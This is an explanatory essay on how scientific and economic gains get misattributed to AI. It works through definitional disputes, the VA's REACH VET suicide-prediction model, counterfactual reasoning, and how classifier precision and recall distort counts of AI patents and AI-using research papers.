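# How scientific and economic gains are misattributed to AI, and what this does to estimates of its impact

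## What counts as AI, and what it means to credit a gain to it

Governments, companies and researchers regularly publish figures for what artificial intelligence (AI) has achieved, such as discoveries made, hours saved or percentage points added to economic growth. Misattribution means crediting AI with a gain that was wholly or partly produced by another cause, or crediting another cause with a gain that AI produced. It matters because people use these figures to forecast what AI will do next and to decide how much to spend on it. Anyone judging such a figure needs to know what its publisher counted as AI and assumed would have happened without AI.

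A suicide-prevention programme at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) shows how easily an existing statistical model can be relabelled as AI. Since 2017 the programme, REACH VET, has run a model over patients' health records every month to identify the 0.1% at each facility with the highest estimated risk, whom staff then contact. McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, describes the model as a penalised logistic regression with 61 variables. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that turns a weighted sum of variables into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The penalty shrinks the weights and drops variables that add little. In February 2024 Worthington (2024) told Congress on the department's behalf that the programme "uses AI", and listed its good results. Three months later another VA official, Carolyn Clancy, said it "was originally a statistical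 model and now has become an AI", according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA is already using AI to identify and assist veterans in crisis* (2024). Yet on McCarthy's timeline the department did not introduce a new version until June 2025, after both statements. That version uses more elaborate techniques, which ORNL's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes as ensemble methods, meaning they combine several models.

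### Official definitions

None of these officials was plainly wrong, because the official definitions allow both labels. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, revised its definition in November 2023. The revised version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has a stated or implied objective and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. Systems may differ in how autonomous they are and whether they keep adapting after deployment.

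The definition depends mostly on the word "infers". In the OECD's *What is AI?*, the word covers building a system as well as using it, so deriving a model from data qualifies, and simple systems can qualify as well as complex ones. On that reading, the VA's regression is AI. The OECD also concedes that no clear line separates AI from other systems. Its example is optical character recognition, software that reads text from an image. People once widely regarded this as AI, and the general public no longer does, although the software still uses textbook AI methods. A gain can therefore stop being credited to AI even though the technology behind it has not changed.

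The European Union's AI Act, a regulation that entered into force in 2024, uses almost the same wording. The European Commission published guidance on it in February 2025 and formally adopted the text that July. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) leave out several kinds of software:

- basic data processing, such as sorting a database, and statistics that only describe, test or chart data, such as a sales dashboard or a significance test on an opinion poll;
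- systems that speed up established optimisation methods or simulations, including machine-learning models that approximate cloud processes inside a physics-based weather forecast;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead by fixed rules;
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

Sources disagree about whether logistic regression counts as AI under the EU's definition. The Commission's guidelines, in their passage on optimisation, describe it as a method that does not go beyond "basic data processing", and add that long-established use can be a sign of this. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that Commission departments had disagreed about this method, which banks use for credit scoring, and that the dispute delayed the guidelines. The Irish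 Council for Civil Liberties responded in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that the law covers logistic regression when it helps to make decisions about people, and that a method's age should be irrelevant. Villalobos-Quesada, in *The EU AI Act Definition of AI System*, thinks the Commission probably meant to exclude tools that speed up fitting regressions, rather than regressions themselves. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

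For measurement, the objection about age is strong. If a method stops being AI once it is familiar, AI's measured contribution will shrink as its successes become routine. An example is IBM's Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, which the OECD uses to illustrate reasoning by an AI system. On a plain reading of the Commission's text, Deep Blue would fall outside the definition because it worked mainly by searching ahead and scoring positions.

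US federal agencies work under a wider rule. *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), from the White House budget office (OMB), told them to leave out robotic process automation and other systems that only follow rules written by people. It also said that no system was too simple to count and that agencies should include doubtful cases. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) keeps the same statutory definition and preference for inclusion. The VA accordingly listed REACH VET, then still a regression model, among the 227 AI uses in its 2024 inventory (Government Executive, 2025).

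### Five things that often arrive together

An office that pays suppliers' invoices digitises them when it replaces paper with electronic records. Automation means having machines or software do work people did, with or without AI, as when software pays every invoice that matches an order, following a rule an employee wrote. An auditor uses statistics to estimate from a sample how many invoices contain errors, and how uncertain that estimate is. Machine learning covers methods that fit a model's behaviour to data. The office could fit a model to past cases of fraud, for instance, so that it can pick out suspicious new invoices. Generative AI refers to models, including large language models, that produce text, code, images or other content. The office might use one to draft its letters to suppliers.

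The boundary between statistics and machine learning is the hardest to draw. A statistician can use a logistic regression to learn how strongly a variable relates to an outcome, and an engineer can use the same regression only to make good predictions. The other boundaries are easier to define than to apply to a budget. An office may introduce all of these technologies within a year or two, find that an invoice now costs half as much to process, and credit the whole saving to the newest one.

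### The counterfactual

To credit a gain to AI is to claim a difference between two outcomes:

*gain from AI = outcome with AI − outcome without AI*

The counterfactual is the outcome that would have occurred without AI. Researchers have to estimate it because they can't observe the same people with and without AI at the same time. They also have to say what "without AI" means, because the gain differs depending on whether the alternative is doing nothing, keeping the old software, or spending the same money on more staff.

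*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy et al., 2021) compared the six months before the VA programme's model flagged a patient with the six months after. The share of flagged patients with a documented suicide attempt fell by 10 percentage points. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit the programme with all 10. But the model's inputs include recent attempts and heavy use of health care, so it tends to flag people at their worst moments, and many of them would have improved anyway (regression to the mean). To allow for this, the researchers applied the same model to records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed. Among the patients flagged in those records, the share still fell by 7 points.

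The researchers also followed patients just below the cut-off, whose share fell by 4 points in the programme period and 3 in the earlier one. The part left for the programme is then

*(10 − 4) − (7 − 3) = 2 percentage points.*

Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to 5 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 6). The adjustment more than doubled the estimate, which is a reason to be careful about its exact size, but both the adjusted and unadjusted estimates point to a reduction.

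This is also the effect of the whole programme, because the comparison removes both the model and the outreach. To isolate the model's effect, the VA would have to offer the same outreach to patients whom clinicians had picked without it. The effect of machine learning is best judged against an older model, an ordinary logistic regression with 381 variables. McCarthy and colleagues report that the machine-learning version predicted about as well with far fewer variables, so machine learning made the model easier to run but brought little or no gain in prediction.

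The result also depends on which outcome is measured. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, found no association between the programme and deaths by suicide. Over 12 months the hazard ratio, where 1 means no difference, was 1.25, with a confidence interval from 0.94 to 1.67. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference would require about 1.4 million patients, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

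### Why shares need not add up

Attribution gets harder when several causes work only in combination. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, point out that AI systems depend on a mix of computing infrastructure, software, data and people. Suppose that a laboratory's output is 100 units a year, and that a new AI method, faster chips and a new dataset together raise it to 130, while any one or two of them have no effect. In symbols,

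*output = 100 + 30 × A × C × D,*

where A (the AI method), C (the chips) and D (the data) each equal 1 if present and 0 if absent. Taking away the AI method loses 30 units. So does taking away the chips, and so does taking away the data. Three analysts could each credit a different cause with 30 units, and all be right about their own counterfactual, yet their credits would add up to 90 when output rose by only 30.

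Adding the causes one at a time does not solve the problem, because the last one added appears to produce the whole gain. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each cause's contribution over every possible order and gives 10 units to each. Those shares add up to the total, but they come from a convention for dividing credit, and a laboratory that gave up the AI method would still lose 30 units.

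A removal test can also give too little credit. If AI and better conventional software could each have produced the 30 units alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero credit.

### Four errors

Most of the disputed figures contain at least one of four errors, each of which can lead to an underestimate or an overestimate of AI's contribution.

**The label is too wide or too narrow.** A company that counts rule-based invoice software as AI overstates its use of AI. A survey limited to chatbots understates AI use because it misses AI inside products people already had, such as Coyle and Poquiz's examples of Microsoft Office and Adobe Acrobat. To label thousands of documents, as in patent counts, researchers use a classifier, which is a rule or trained model that sorts items into AI and not AI. The classifier's precision is the share of the items it flags as AI that truly are,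 and its recall is the share of true AI items that it flags. The numbers below are invented.

| | Truly AI | Not AI | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged as AI | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision here is 80 out of 120, or 67%, and recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The classifier flags 120 documents as AI when there are 100. A stricter classifier might flag 50, of which 48 are right. Its precision would be 96%, but its recall would be 48% and its count half the true number. Precision also depends on how common AI documents are. If only 10 of the 1,000 documents were AI, a classifier with the same error rates would find 8 of them and wrongly flag about 44 others, giving a count about five times the true number.

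The same measures apply to any sorting rule, including the VA's. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* puts the model's precision for deaths by suicide at 0.05% and its false negative rate at 98.1%, or a recall of 1.9%. Yet McCarthy and colleagues note that patients in the original model's top tier died by suicide at 30 times the average rate. Both findings can be true because suicide is rare and the model flags only one patient in a thousand.

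**A joint cause is left out.** Worthington's testimony reported the results of a whole clinical programme under the words "uses AI", which leaves out the programme's other parts. AI is the cause left out when a firm installs new computers and AI tools in the same year and its accounts credit the gain to the computers alone.

**The comparison is weak.** Because of regression to the mean, the VA's raw 10-point fall was far larger than the part attributable to the programme. A weak comparison can also hide a gain. If workers in the group meant to work without AI use it on their own phones, the measured difference between the groups shrinks.

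**Inventories and national accounts can measure the wrong quantity.** The VA's AI inventory grew from 227 entries in 2024 to 367 in 2025, up 62%. But Nextgov/FCW's *VA's latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026) found that 72 of the 367 were retired and that active uses had grown from 130 to 138, or about 6%. Entry counts can also understate use, because OMB let agencies report 20 common uses collectively in 2025, including drafting documents and generating code. National accounts can also miss AI's use and benefits. Coyle and Poquiz note that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so most users were paying nothing that would appear as household spending. They also describe a law firm that drafts contracts in minutes instead of billable hours. Its revenue may fall even though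 its clients get the same service faster.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, because the mix of industries changes or because methods improve, so we cannot tell from the recent US figures alone whether AI is the cause. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), also called multi-factor productivity, is the part of output growth not explained by growth in labour and capital. For example, if output grows by 3% and growth in labour and capital accounts for 2 percentage points, TFP growth is 1 percentage point. Because economists calculate it as a remainder, it includes measurement errors and every other kind of improvement along with any effect of AI.

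## How many patents are AI patents

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention for a limited time, and in return the inventor publishes how it works. Patent offices hold millions of patents, dated and sorted by technology, so economists and governments use them to count inventions, compare countries and test whether AI raises productivity. But *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither country's patent office has an official category for AI patents. Researchers have to build their own classifiers, and the count depends heavily on the classifier.

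Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring artificial intelligence*, used four classifiers to identify AI patents among the US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. Depending on the classifier, AI patents made up between 3% and 17% of the patents granted in 2019. Over the whole period, the total ranged from about 54,000 to about 595,000.

### Four ways to find an AI patent

The **keyword** method searches patent text for more than 40 terms covering learning algorithms, symbolic systems (such as pattern recognition) and robotics. Hötte and colleagues found that four of these terms identify most of the sample: machine learning, neural network, robot and pattern recognition.

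The **science** method counts a patent as AI if it cites AI papers, including conference proceedings, regardless of the patent's own vocabulary. The result is affected by citation habits, which differ between fields. Pharmaceutical manufacturing accounts for 17% of this method's sample and about 1% of each of the other methods' samples, partly because academic inventors file many biotechnology patents.

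The World Intellectual Property Organization (**WIPO**), a United Nations agency, searches for AI patents by both keywords and the codes that patent offices use to sort inventions by technology. A phrase that is too vague on its own can count if the patent also has a suitable computing code.

Researchers at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) trained a machine learning model on examples of AI patents and other patents, then used it to estimate how likely each document was to be about AI.

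| Method | Patents, 1990–2019 | Growth, 2000–09 | Growth, 2010–19 | Top four firms' share | Publicly supported, 2010–17 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword | 54,145 | 39% | 377% | 12% | 33% |
| Science | 178,004 | 132% | 91% | 17% | 52% |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 121% | 302% | 16% | 28% |
| USPTO | 595,047 | 116% | 107% | 18% | 22% |

Together the four methods flag about 732,000 different patents, but only 10,062 of them (1.37%) appear in all four samples. The overlap is small partly because the samples differ so much in size. Even if every keyword patent appeared in the other three samples, the overlap would be only about 7%. But the methods also pick out different patents, since only 19% of the keyword patents appear in all three other samples.

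### What holds under every method

Under all four definitions, AI patents made up 1–2% of US patents in the 1990s, and their share has grown since. In each sample, a growing number of non-AI patents from many fields cite the AI patents. Hötte and colleagues consider this consistent with AI being a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the economy and prompts inventions elsewhere, as electricity did.

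The leading firms are also much the same, with IBM, Microsoft and Google among the top five under every method. The top four firms hold 12% to 18% of the AI patents owned by companies, and Hötte and colleagues found no consistent rise in concentration over the three decades. Their description of AI patenting as concentrated in a few firms therefore needs some qualification.

The measured growth in AI patents depends on the method used to count them. The keyword and WIPO samples grew much faster in the 2010s than in the 2000s, whereas growth slowed in the other two samples. Neural networks improved greatly in the 2010s, which makes the acceleration plausible, but a keyword search also picks up changes in terminology. An inventor who fitted a model to data might have called it "statistical estimation" in 2005 and "machine learning" in 2018. Hötte and colleagues warn that recent buzzwords may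 have influenced their keyword and WIPO results.

The share of AI patents that had public funding is just as uncertain. In the science sample, about half of the patents from 2010 to 2017 had public research support, compared with 22% in the USPTO sample. A government could use the same patent system to argue that it paid for half of AI invention or about a fifth of it, depending on which sample it chose.

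All of these samples end before ChatGPT's release. A newer search, in the OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025), combines technology codes with an AI vocabulary that takes account of generative AI.

### How the US patent office builds its dataset

The USPTO's classifier produces the largest sample and is the basis of a public dataset that many economists use. Toole, Pairolero and colleagues (2020), in *Inventing AI*, describe the original version. It divides AI into eight component technologies: machine learning, natural language processing, speech, computer vision, evolutionary computation (which improves solutions through random changes and selection), knowledge processing (which stores facts and derives new ones), planning and control, and AI hardware. For each component, the researchers trained a separate model. For machine learning, they took the following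 steps:

1. They searched several patent classification systems for documents that were very likely to be about machine learning. The 959 documents they found became the "seed", or positive examples.
2. They set aside about 532,000 documents with links to the seed through citations, shared patent families or technology codes, because some of these might also be about machine learning.
3. From the remaining 11 million or so, they drew 15,000 documents at random. These became the "anti-seed", or negative examples.
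4. They trained a neural network to tell the two groups apart from each document's abstract, legal claims and citations.
5. They applied the network to all the documents and counted those with a probability of at least 50%.

The dataset counts a document as AI if it passes the test for any of the eight components. The original version flagged 1.26 million of 11.7 million patents and published applications. Of the flagged documents, 149,000, or about one in eight, passed the machine-learning test, while 769,000 passed the test for planning and control and 401,000 passed the test for AI hardware. Some documents passed more than one test.

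These two large categories can easily include ordinary automation and ordinary chips. Planning and control covers systems that plan how to reach a goal and then act on the plan. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) notes that many patent applications describe moving and manipulating data through programmable logic, and that it is hard to say when this becomes AI. For example, a factory controller that reads a temperature and closes a valve follows a fixed rule, while one that works out the cheapest sequence of valve settings for the day is closer to planning. Patents for the two may use very similar language.

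AI hardware patents are hard to identify because a faster general-purpose chip speeds up AI along with everything else, and patents on AI software often describe the computer that runs it. Pairolero and colleagues reviewed 30 documents on which the old and new versions of the dataset disagreed about AI hardware. The new version had flagged 18 of them as AI hardware, and the reviewers accepted only 5.

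The office says it deliberately chose a broad definition. Planning and knowledge processing are established parts of AI research, and users who want a narrower count can select only the machine-learning patents. Reading the total as a count of inventions based on modern machine learning is a mistake.

The definition is also hard for people to apply. To test the original models, Toole and colleagues drew 368 documents at random from outside the training examples. Two of four patent examiners with AI experience read each document, and a fifth settled disagreements. At least one of the two called a document AI in 115 cases, but both did so in only 31. The final count was 40. The models had flagged 37 documents, including 15 of those 40, so their precision (the share of flagged documents that were AI) was 40.5% and their recall (the share of AI documents they flagged) was 37.5%.

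The 2023 update uses a newer language model to represent the text, and its training examples include documents close to the boundary between AI and other technologies. It flags about 50% more documents a year than the original. Of the documents up to 2020 that either version flags as AI, 55% are flagged by only one. On a sample of these disputed documents, Pairolero and colleagues found that the new version had a precision of 68% and a recall of 79%, compared with 50% and 21% for the original, though these overall scores rest on just 30 documents. In a larger check of 300 documents that only the new version had flagged, three reviewers judged 100 each. One accepted 59% as AI and another 20%. The documents were a random sample, so most of that gap probably comes from the reviewers' different ideas of what AI is.

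### Correcting a count for errors

A researcher who knows a classifier's precision and recall can correct its count. The number of AI patents that the classifier correctly flags equals the true number multiplied by recall. It also equals the flagged number multiplied by precision. Setting the two equal gives

*true count = flagged × precision ÷ recall.*

For the examiners' sample, this gives 37 × 0.405 ÷ 0.375 = 40, which is the correct number. The original models missed most of the AI documents, and most of the documents they flagged were not AI, but these errors nearly cancelled out, so their total was only 8% too low. A dataset like this can give a reasonable estimate of how many AI patents exist and still be unreliable for identifying which patents, or which firms' patents, are AI.

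Errors usually don't cancel out this closely. Toole and colleagues also recreated WIPO's search and tested it on the same 368 documents. It flagged 6 as AI, 4 of them correctly, so its precision was 67% and its recall 10%. The example below applies these rates to an imaginary year and compares the result with that of an invented high-recall classifier.

| | Low recall | High recall |
|---|---:|---:|
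| Patents flagged | 3,000 | 32,000 |
| Precision | 67% | 50% |
| Recall | 10% | 80% |
| Correctly flagged | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Corrected count | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Both raw counts are consistent with a true total of 20,000 AI patents, even though they differ more than tenfold, about as much as the smallest and largest samples in Hötte and colleagues' comparison. The low-recall search misses most of the 20,000, while the high-recall classifier finds most of them but also includes 16,000 patents that aren't AI.

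The corrected count depends on the test used to measure precision and recall. Precision divided by recall equals the number of true AI documents in the test sample divided by the number flagged, which for the WIPO search is 40 ÷ 6, or 6.7. If the search had happened to flag 8 documents, the ratio would be 5 and the corrected count 15,000. The test sample must also resemble the patents being counted, and reviewers must judge both classifiers by the same definition of AI. If one set of reviewers counts robot controllers as AI and another does not, the corrected counts will still disagree.

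Users of the official dataset can also adjust the count themselves, because the USPTO publishes each document's probability as well as its yes-or-no label. Pairolero and colleagues estimate that raising the threshold from 50% to about 86% would roughly balance precision and recall, and so give a more accurate total. Raising it to 93% would reproduce the original dataset's count.

### A newer classifier trained on the same examples

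In 2026, Fang and colleagues trained a replacement for the USPTO's classifier. They took PatentSBERTa, a language model already trained on patent text, and trained it further on the USPTO's seed and anti-seed documents, keeping a fifth of them for testing. On those test documents, their classifier had an average precision of 97.0% and a recall of 91.3%. They compared these scores with the USPTO classifier's 40.5% precision and 37.5% recall, and concluded that the USPTO's classifier misses nearly 63% of AI patents. They left evolutionary computation out of their later analysis because it had too few examples.

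That conclusion about the official classifier is well supported, at least for the original version, because it comes from the patent examiners' own review, in which the models missed 25 of 40 AI documents. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the two pairs of scores come from different tests. The examiners' sample was random and included borderline cases. The seed and anti-seed are easier to separate, because the USPTO chose documents that were very likely to be AI and others that were very unlikely to be. In Toole and colleagues' figures, the original official model had a precision of 94% and a recall of 96% on the machine-learning seed and anti-seed. Those scores are inflated because the model had trained on the same documents, but they are far closer to the new classifier's scores than the 40.5% and 37.5% from the examiners' review.

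Fang and colleagues offer other evidence that their classifier is better. They compared the patents that only one of the two classifiers labels as AI with the patents that both do. The patents that only the new classifier flags have stronger citation links to this agreed group than those that only the official one flags. Their vocabulary is also closer to the group's in every field except natural language processing. This suggests a real improvement. But the new classifier helped to define the agreed group, and both classifiers learned from the USPTO's examples, so the comparison can't show whether those examples were right.

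A classifier's score against labelled data measures how well it reproduces the labellers' judgement. Fang and colleagues call the training data manually labelled, but Toole and colleagues describe a mostly automatic process of database searches and random draws. Examiners checked 216 documents from each group and agreed with about 92% of the labels. If the training examples include motor controllers labelled as planning and control, a classifier that flags similar controllers will score well. A precision of 97% therefore means close agreement with the USPTO's broad definition. An economist counting only machine-learning inventions could find a much lower precision for the same patents.

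Wu, Min and colleagues, in *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, try to improve the labels that mark patents as AI. They found substantial limitations in the performance of widely used methods. Their own approach borrows from positive-unlabelled learning, which starts from known positive examples and treats everything else as unknown rather than negative. They used patent technology codes to refine the labels, and report that their models substantially outperform existing methods, including the USPTO's. Better labels can correct misclassified patents, but people still have to decide whether a motor controller should count as AI.

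### The United States and China

Using their classifier, Fang and colleagues counted 183,302 AI patents granted in China in 2023 and 48,197 in the United States, a ratio of almost four to one. But AI patents made up a similar share of all patents in the two countries, 20.5% in China and 21.2% in the United States, so China's lead that year came from granting more patents overall. China's AI share had risen from only 3% in 2014, when the US share was 15%.

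These figures count the patents that each country's office granted, regardless of who invented them. In Hötte and colleagues' older samples, between a quarter and two-fifths of US AI patents came from applicants outside the United States. Fang and colleagues' US total for 2023, 227,499 patents of all kinds, also looks low, because their other figures imply an average of about 290,000 a year since 2010. If missing records explain some of the decline they describe in US patenting since 2020, the count of US AI patents is too low, though AI's share of US patents may be about right.

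The classifier's accuracy on Chinese patents is also less certain, because it was trained only on US examples. Fang and colleagues applied it to English versions of the Chinese abstracts and claims. They found that the Chinese patents it flagged cited US AI patents more than other Chinese patents did, and that their vocabulary was closer to that of US AI patents. This shows that the classifier picks up something related to AI in China, but it does not measure the classifier's precision or recall there.

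Planning is the largest AI field in both countries, at about 14% of all patents, so it probably covers well over half of the patents that Fang and colleagues count as AI. If planning includes conventional industrial control, the number of AI patents will partly reflect how much factory equipment a country's inventors patent.

### From patents to economic gain

Patent counts are useful for studying invention. If researchers apply the same classifier every year, the counts can show whether AI patenting is growing, in which fields, and which firms are doing it. Findings that hold under all four of Hötte and colleagues' methods are the safest to use.

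A patent count includes inventions that nobody uses, and it does not show whether an invention made anything cheaper or better. It can also miss large gains, such as when a bank saves millions with a model it keeps secret. Hötte and colleagues note that patents do not capture the spread of AI through the economy, improvements in how firms work, or AI services and data, and that some industries protect their ideas in other ways.

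Fang and colleagues estimated the value of listed firms' patents from how the stock market reacted when the patents became public. By this measure, AI patents were worth more than others in both countries, especially in machine learning and natural language processing. These values reflect what investors expect firms to earn from their patents, which can include profits taken from competitors as well as gains to the economy. Those expectations can also change because of events outside the firm. Wu and colleagues found, for example, that the release of ChatGPT raised the market value of AI patents.

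Economists can also test whether firms with more AI patents become more productive, but misclassified patents can bias the result. Random mistakes blur the difference between firms with many AI patents and firms with few, which makes AI's effect look smaller than it is. Systematic mistakes can make it look larger. Suppose a manufacturer installs conventional robots, patents their control systems and raises its output per hour. If a classifier labels those patents as AI, the economist would credit AI with a gain from older automation. Even with a perfect classifier, the economist would still have to estimate how productive firms would have been without AI.

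## How much research uses AI, and whether AI makes scientists more productive

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) applied a classifier to 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and flagged 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI. Scientists who used AI received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not and published "3.02 times more" papers a year, which the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* gives as 3.02 times as many. Physics World reported the result as cause and effect, writing that using AI "increases scientists' productivity and impact".

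These figures had changed a great deal since the first version of the study, *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (2024).

| | First version | Published version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers examined | 67.9 million | 41.3 million |
| Papers flagged as AI | 1,068,694 (1.57%) | 310,957 (0.75%) |
| Classifier's F1 score (explained below) | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| AI users' papers per year, relative to others | 1.67 times | 3.02 times |
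| AI users' citations per year, relative to others | 3.16 times | 4.84 times |
| How much sooner AI users led a team | about 4 years | 1.37 years |

The number of papers examined fell by 39%, but the number flagged fell by 71%. The classifier's accuracy score barely changed, so readers of either version had no warning that the count could change so much.

### What the classifier counts as AI

Hao and colleagues took BERT, a language model trained on general text, and trained it further to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts. They used papers in the six sciences from eight AI journals and conferences as positive examples, and a random 1% of the remaining papers as negative ones. They then used the model to find more AI venues and trained it again on papers from those. This method doesn't require anyone to choose keywords, but it identifies papers by their resemblance to those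 in AI venues, which also publish work that uses older statistical methods.

The researchers counted the method names in the flagged abstracts to see which methods the classifier had detected. From 2006 to 2015, the three most common were support vector machines, artificial neural networks and principal component analysis. In 2025, support vector machines still ranked second, ahead of large language models, and logistic regression ranked tenth. Among chemistry papers that year, principal component analysis ranked second.

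A support vector machine learns from examples of two groups, such as healthy and diseased tissue, and finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. It then classifies a new sample by which side of the boundary it falls on. This is machine learning by any usual definition, though it is much simpler than the neural networks behind today's chatbots.

Principal component analysis condenses many related measurements into a few. Suppose a chemist measures 50 properties of each of 200 wines, and many of the properties rise and fall together. The method finds the weighted sum of the properties that varies most from wine to wine, then the one that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Plotting the wines by two or three of these sums may be enough to show which are alike. The statistician Karl Pearson published the method in 1901. Hao and colleagues used it themselves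 to check their measurements of how similar papers are, and few people would call that check AI.

A paper that mentions principal component analysis may also use a neural network, so these rankings do not show how many papers a narrower definition of AI would exclude. However, *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) uses a list that classifies principal component analysis as a conventional statistical method rather than as AI.

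### Why a rare category is hard to count

Twelve people with experience of AI research tested Hao and colleagues' classifier on 1,320 papers. Three of them read each paper, and they almost always agreed. Measured against their majority verdicts, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.875. The F1 score combines precision and recall into a single number:

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).*

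A perfect classifier scores 1. A score of 0.875 can mean that precision and recall are both 87.5%, or that one is 78% and the other 100%. Correcting the count as in the patent example (flagged × precision ÷ recall) gives about 242,000 AI papers if precision is 78% and recall is 100%, and about 400,000 if those figures are reversed.

Even that range assumes that the 1,320 papers resemble the other 41 million. If the sample were random, as Hao and colleagues describe it, the classifier would flag about 10 of its papers. Their reported scores are possible only if it flagged far more. For example, the classifier scored 0.920 on a group of 33 biology papers from 2015 to 2022. With only 33 papers, it could get that score only by flagging 23 AI papers correctly and making 4 mistakes. At least 23 of the 33 were therefore AI papers, while a random sample of that size would be unlikely to include more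 than one or two.

Adding AI papers to a test sample is sensible when they are rare, but the effect on measured accuracy depends on how the researchers chose them. If they added papers that the classifier had flagged, the measured precision should roughly hold for the whole collection. The measured recall would be too high, because any AI papers the classifier missed are among the 41 million it didn't flag, and the sample would contain few of those. If they instead added papers already known to be about AI, the measured precision would be too high, because the sample would contain too few of the non-AI papers that the classifier might wrongly flag.

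The false-positive rate is the share of non-AI papers that a classifier wrongly flags. Because about 41 million of the papers are non-AI papers, even a tiny rate produces many errors. The rates below are hypothetical.

| False-positive rate | Papers wrongly flagged | Share of the 310,957 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05% | about 20,000 | 7% |
| 0.1% | about 41,000 | 13% |
| 0.25% | about 102,000 | 33% |
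| 0.5% | about 205,000 | 66% |

The true false-positive rate can't be much above 0.75%, or the classifier would have flagged more papers than it did. A test of this size can't narrow the rate much further. A rate of 0.5% means five mistakes in 1,000 ordinary papers, and a classifier that made no mistakes on 1,000 papers could still have a true rate of 0.3%. Hao and colleagues give one example of a false positive, a 2006 geology paper in which the classifier put weight on the word "deep", which described uncertainty. They consider such cases rare.

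The same arithmetic applies to missed papers. If one in 200 of the unflagged papers used AI, the classifier missed about 205,000.

### Other ways to count AI papers

*Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) counts 5.2 million AI papers from 2000 to 2024, found by searching titles, abstracts and author keywords for 203 terms. The terms include "machine learning" and "neural network", but also "image processing", which matched 579,000 papers, "virtual reality" (192,000) and "unmanned aerial vehicle" (107,000). The total count depends on terms like these, though the main findings held with much shorter lists.

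They also checked the keyword search against the full texts of about 121,500 papers whose authors had acknowledged using a supercomputer. A language model classified each paper as involving AI or not.

| | Full text: AI | Full text: not AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Keywords: AI** | 8,692 | 2,254 |
| **Keywords: not AI** | 5,312 | 105,275 |

If the language model's labels were right, 79.4% of the papers the keyword search flagged were AI papers (its precision), and the search found 62.1% of all the AI papers (its recall). The model's "AI" labels seem reliable, since the researchers read 200 of the papers it labeled that way and found explicit evidence of AI in 195. The search flagged 10,946 papers, 22% fewer than the 14,004 the model identified from the full texts.

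About 12% of the papers in this collection use AI. The search wrongly flagged 2.1% of the papers that don't, so it could overcount in collections where AI is rare. Among 100,000 papers of which 1,000 used AI, the same error rates would produce 621 correct flags and about 2,075 wrong ones, making the count 2.7 times too high. The false-positive rate may well be lower outside supercomputing, where papers contain less computing vocabulary, but error rates measured on one collection can't be assumed to hold for another.

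The OECD relies on subject tags in OpenAlex, the open research database that Hao and colleagues also used. Hung (2025) explains in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* that a paper counts if OpenAlex tags it with the field of AI or machine learning. Papers on computer vision or speech recognition count only if they also have one of those two tags. Hung calls the resulting set conservative and notes that a broader definition would include more applied work. A biology paper that uses a neural network to count cells might have only biology tags. The rule is therefore better for comparing countries' research on AI than for measuring how much of science uses it.

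In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) aimed for the widest definition. They counted every paper whose abstract contained a term from a list reviewed by AI experts, whether the paper's authors had built an AI system, used one or criticised one. They left out ambiguous abbreviations such as "ML", which can also mean millilitres. Nearly 9% of papers in 2022 met this definition.

Castro-Torres and colleagues distinguish works that use AI as a research method from those that only discuss it. They had a language model copy the sentences describing methods from each abstract, list those methods and label each one as AI or not. This should exclude works such as an essay on the ethics of AI. Using AI is harder to separate from developing it, because engineers often build a new AI method to solve the problem they are studying. Among 2024 works that reported any method, the share using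 AI was 10.7% in the physical sciences and engineering, 4.4% in the life sciences, 3.8% in the health sciences and 2.8% in the social sciences and humanities.

To test these labels, five people read 911 abstracts, selected so that the language model had labelled about a third as using AI. The model's precision was 86% and its recall 98%. Precision is lower than recall only when false positives outnumber missed papers, so the model made more false positives than misses. Castro-Torres and colleagues report the reverse, and argue on that basis that they are unlikely to have overestimated AI use.

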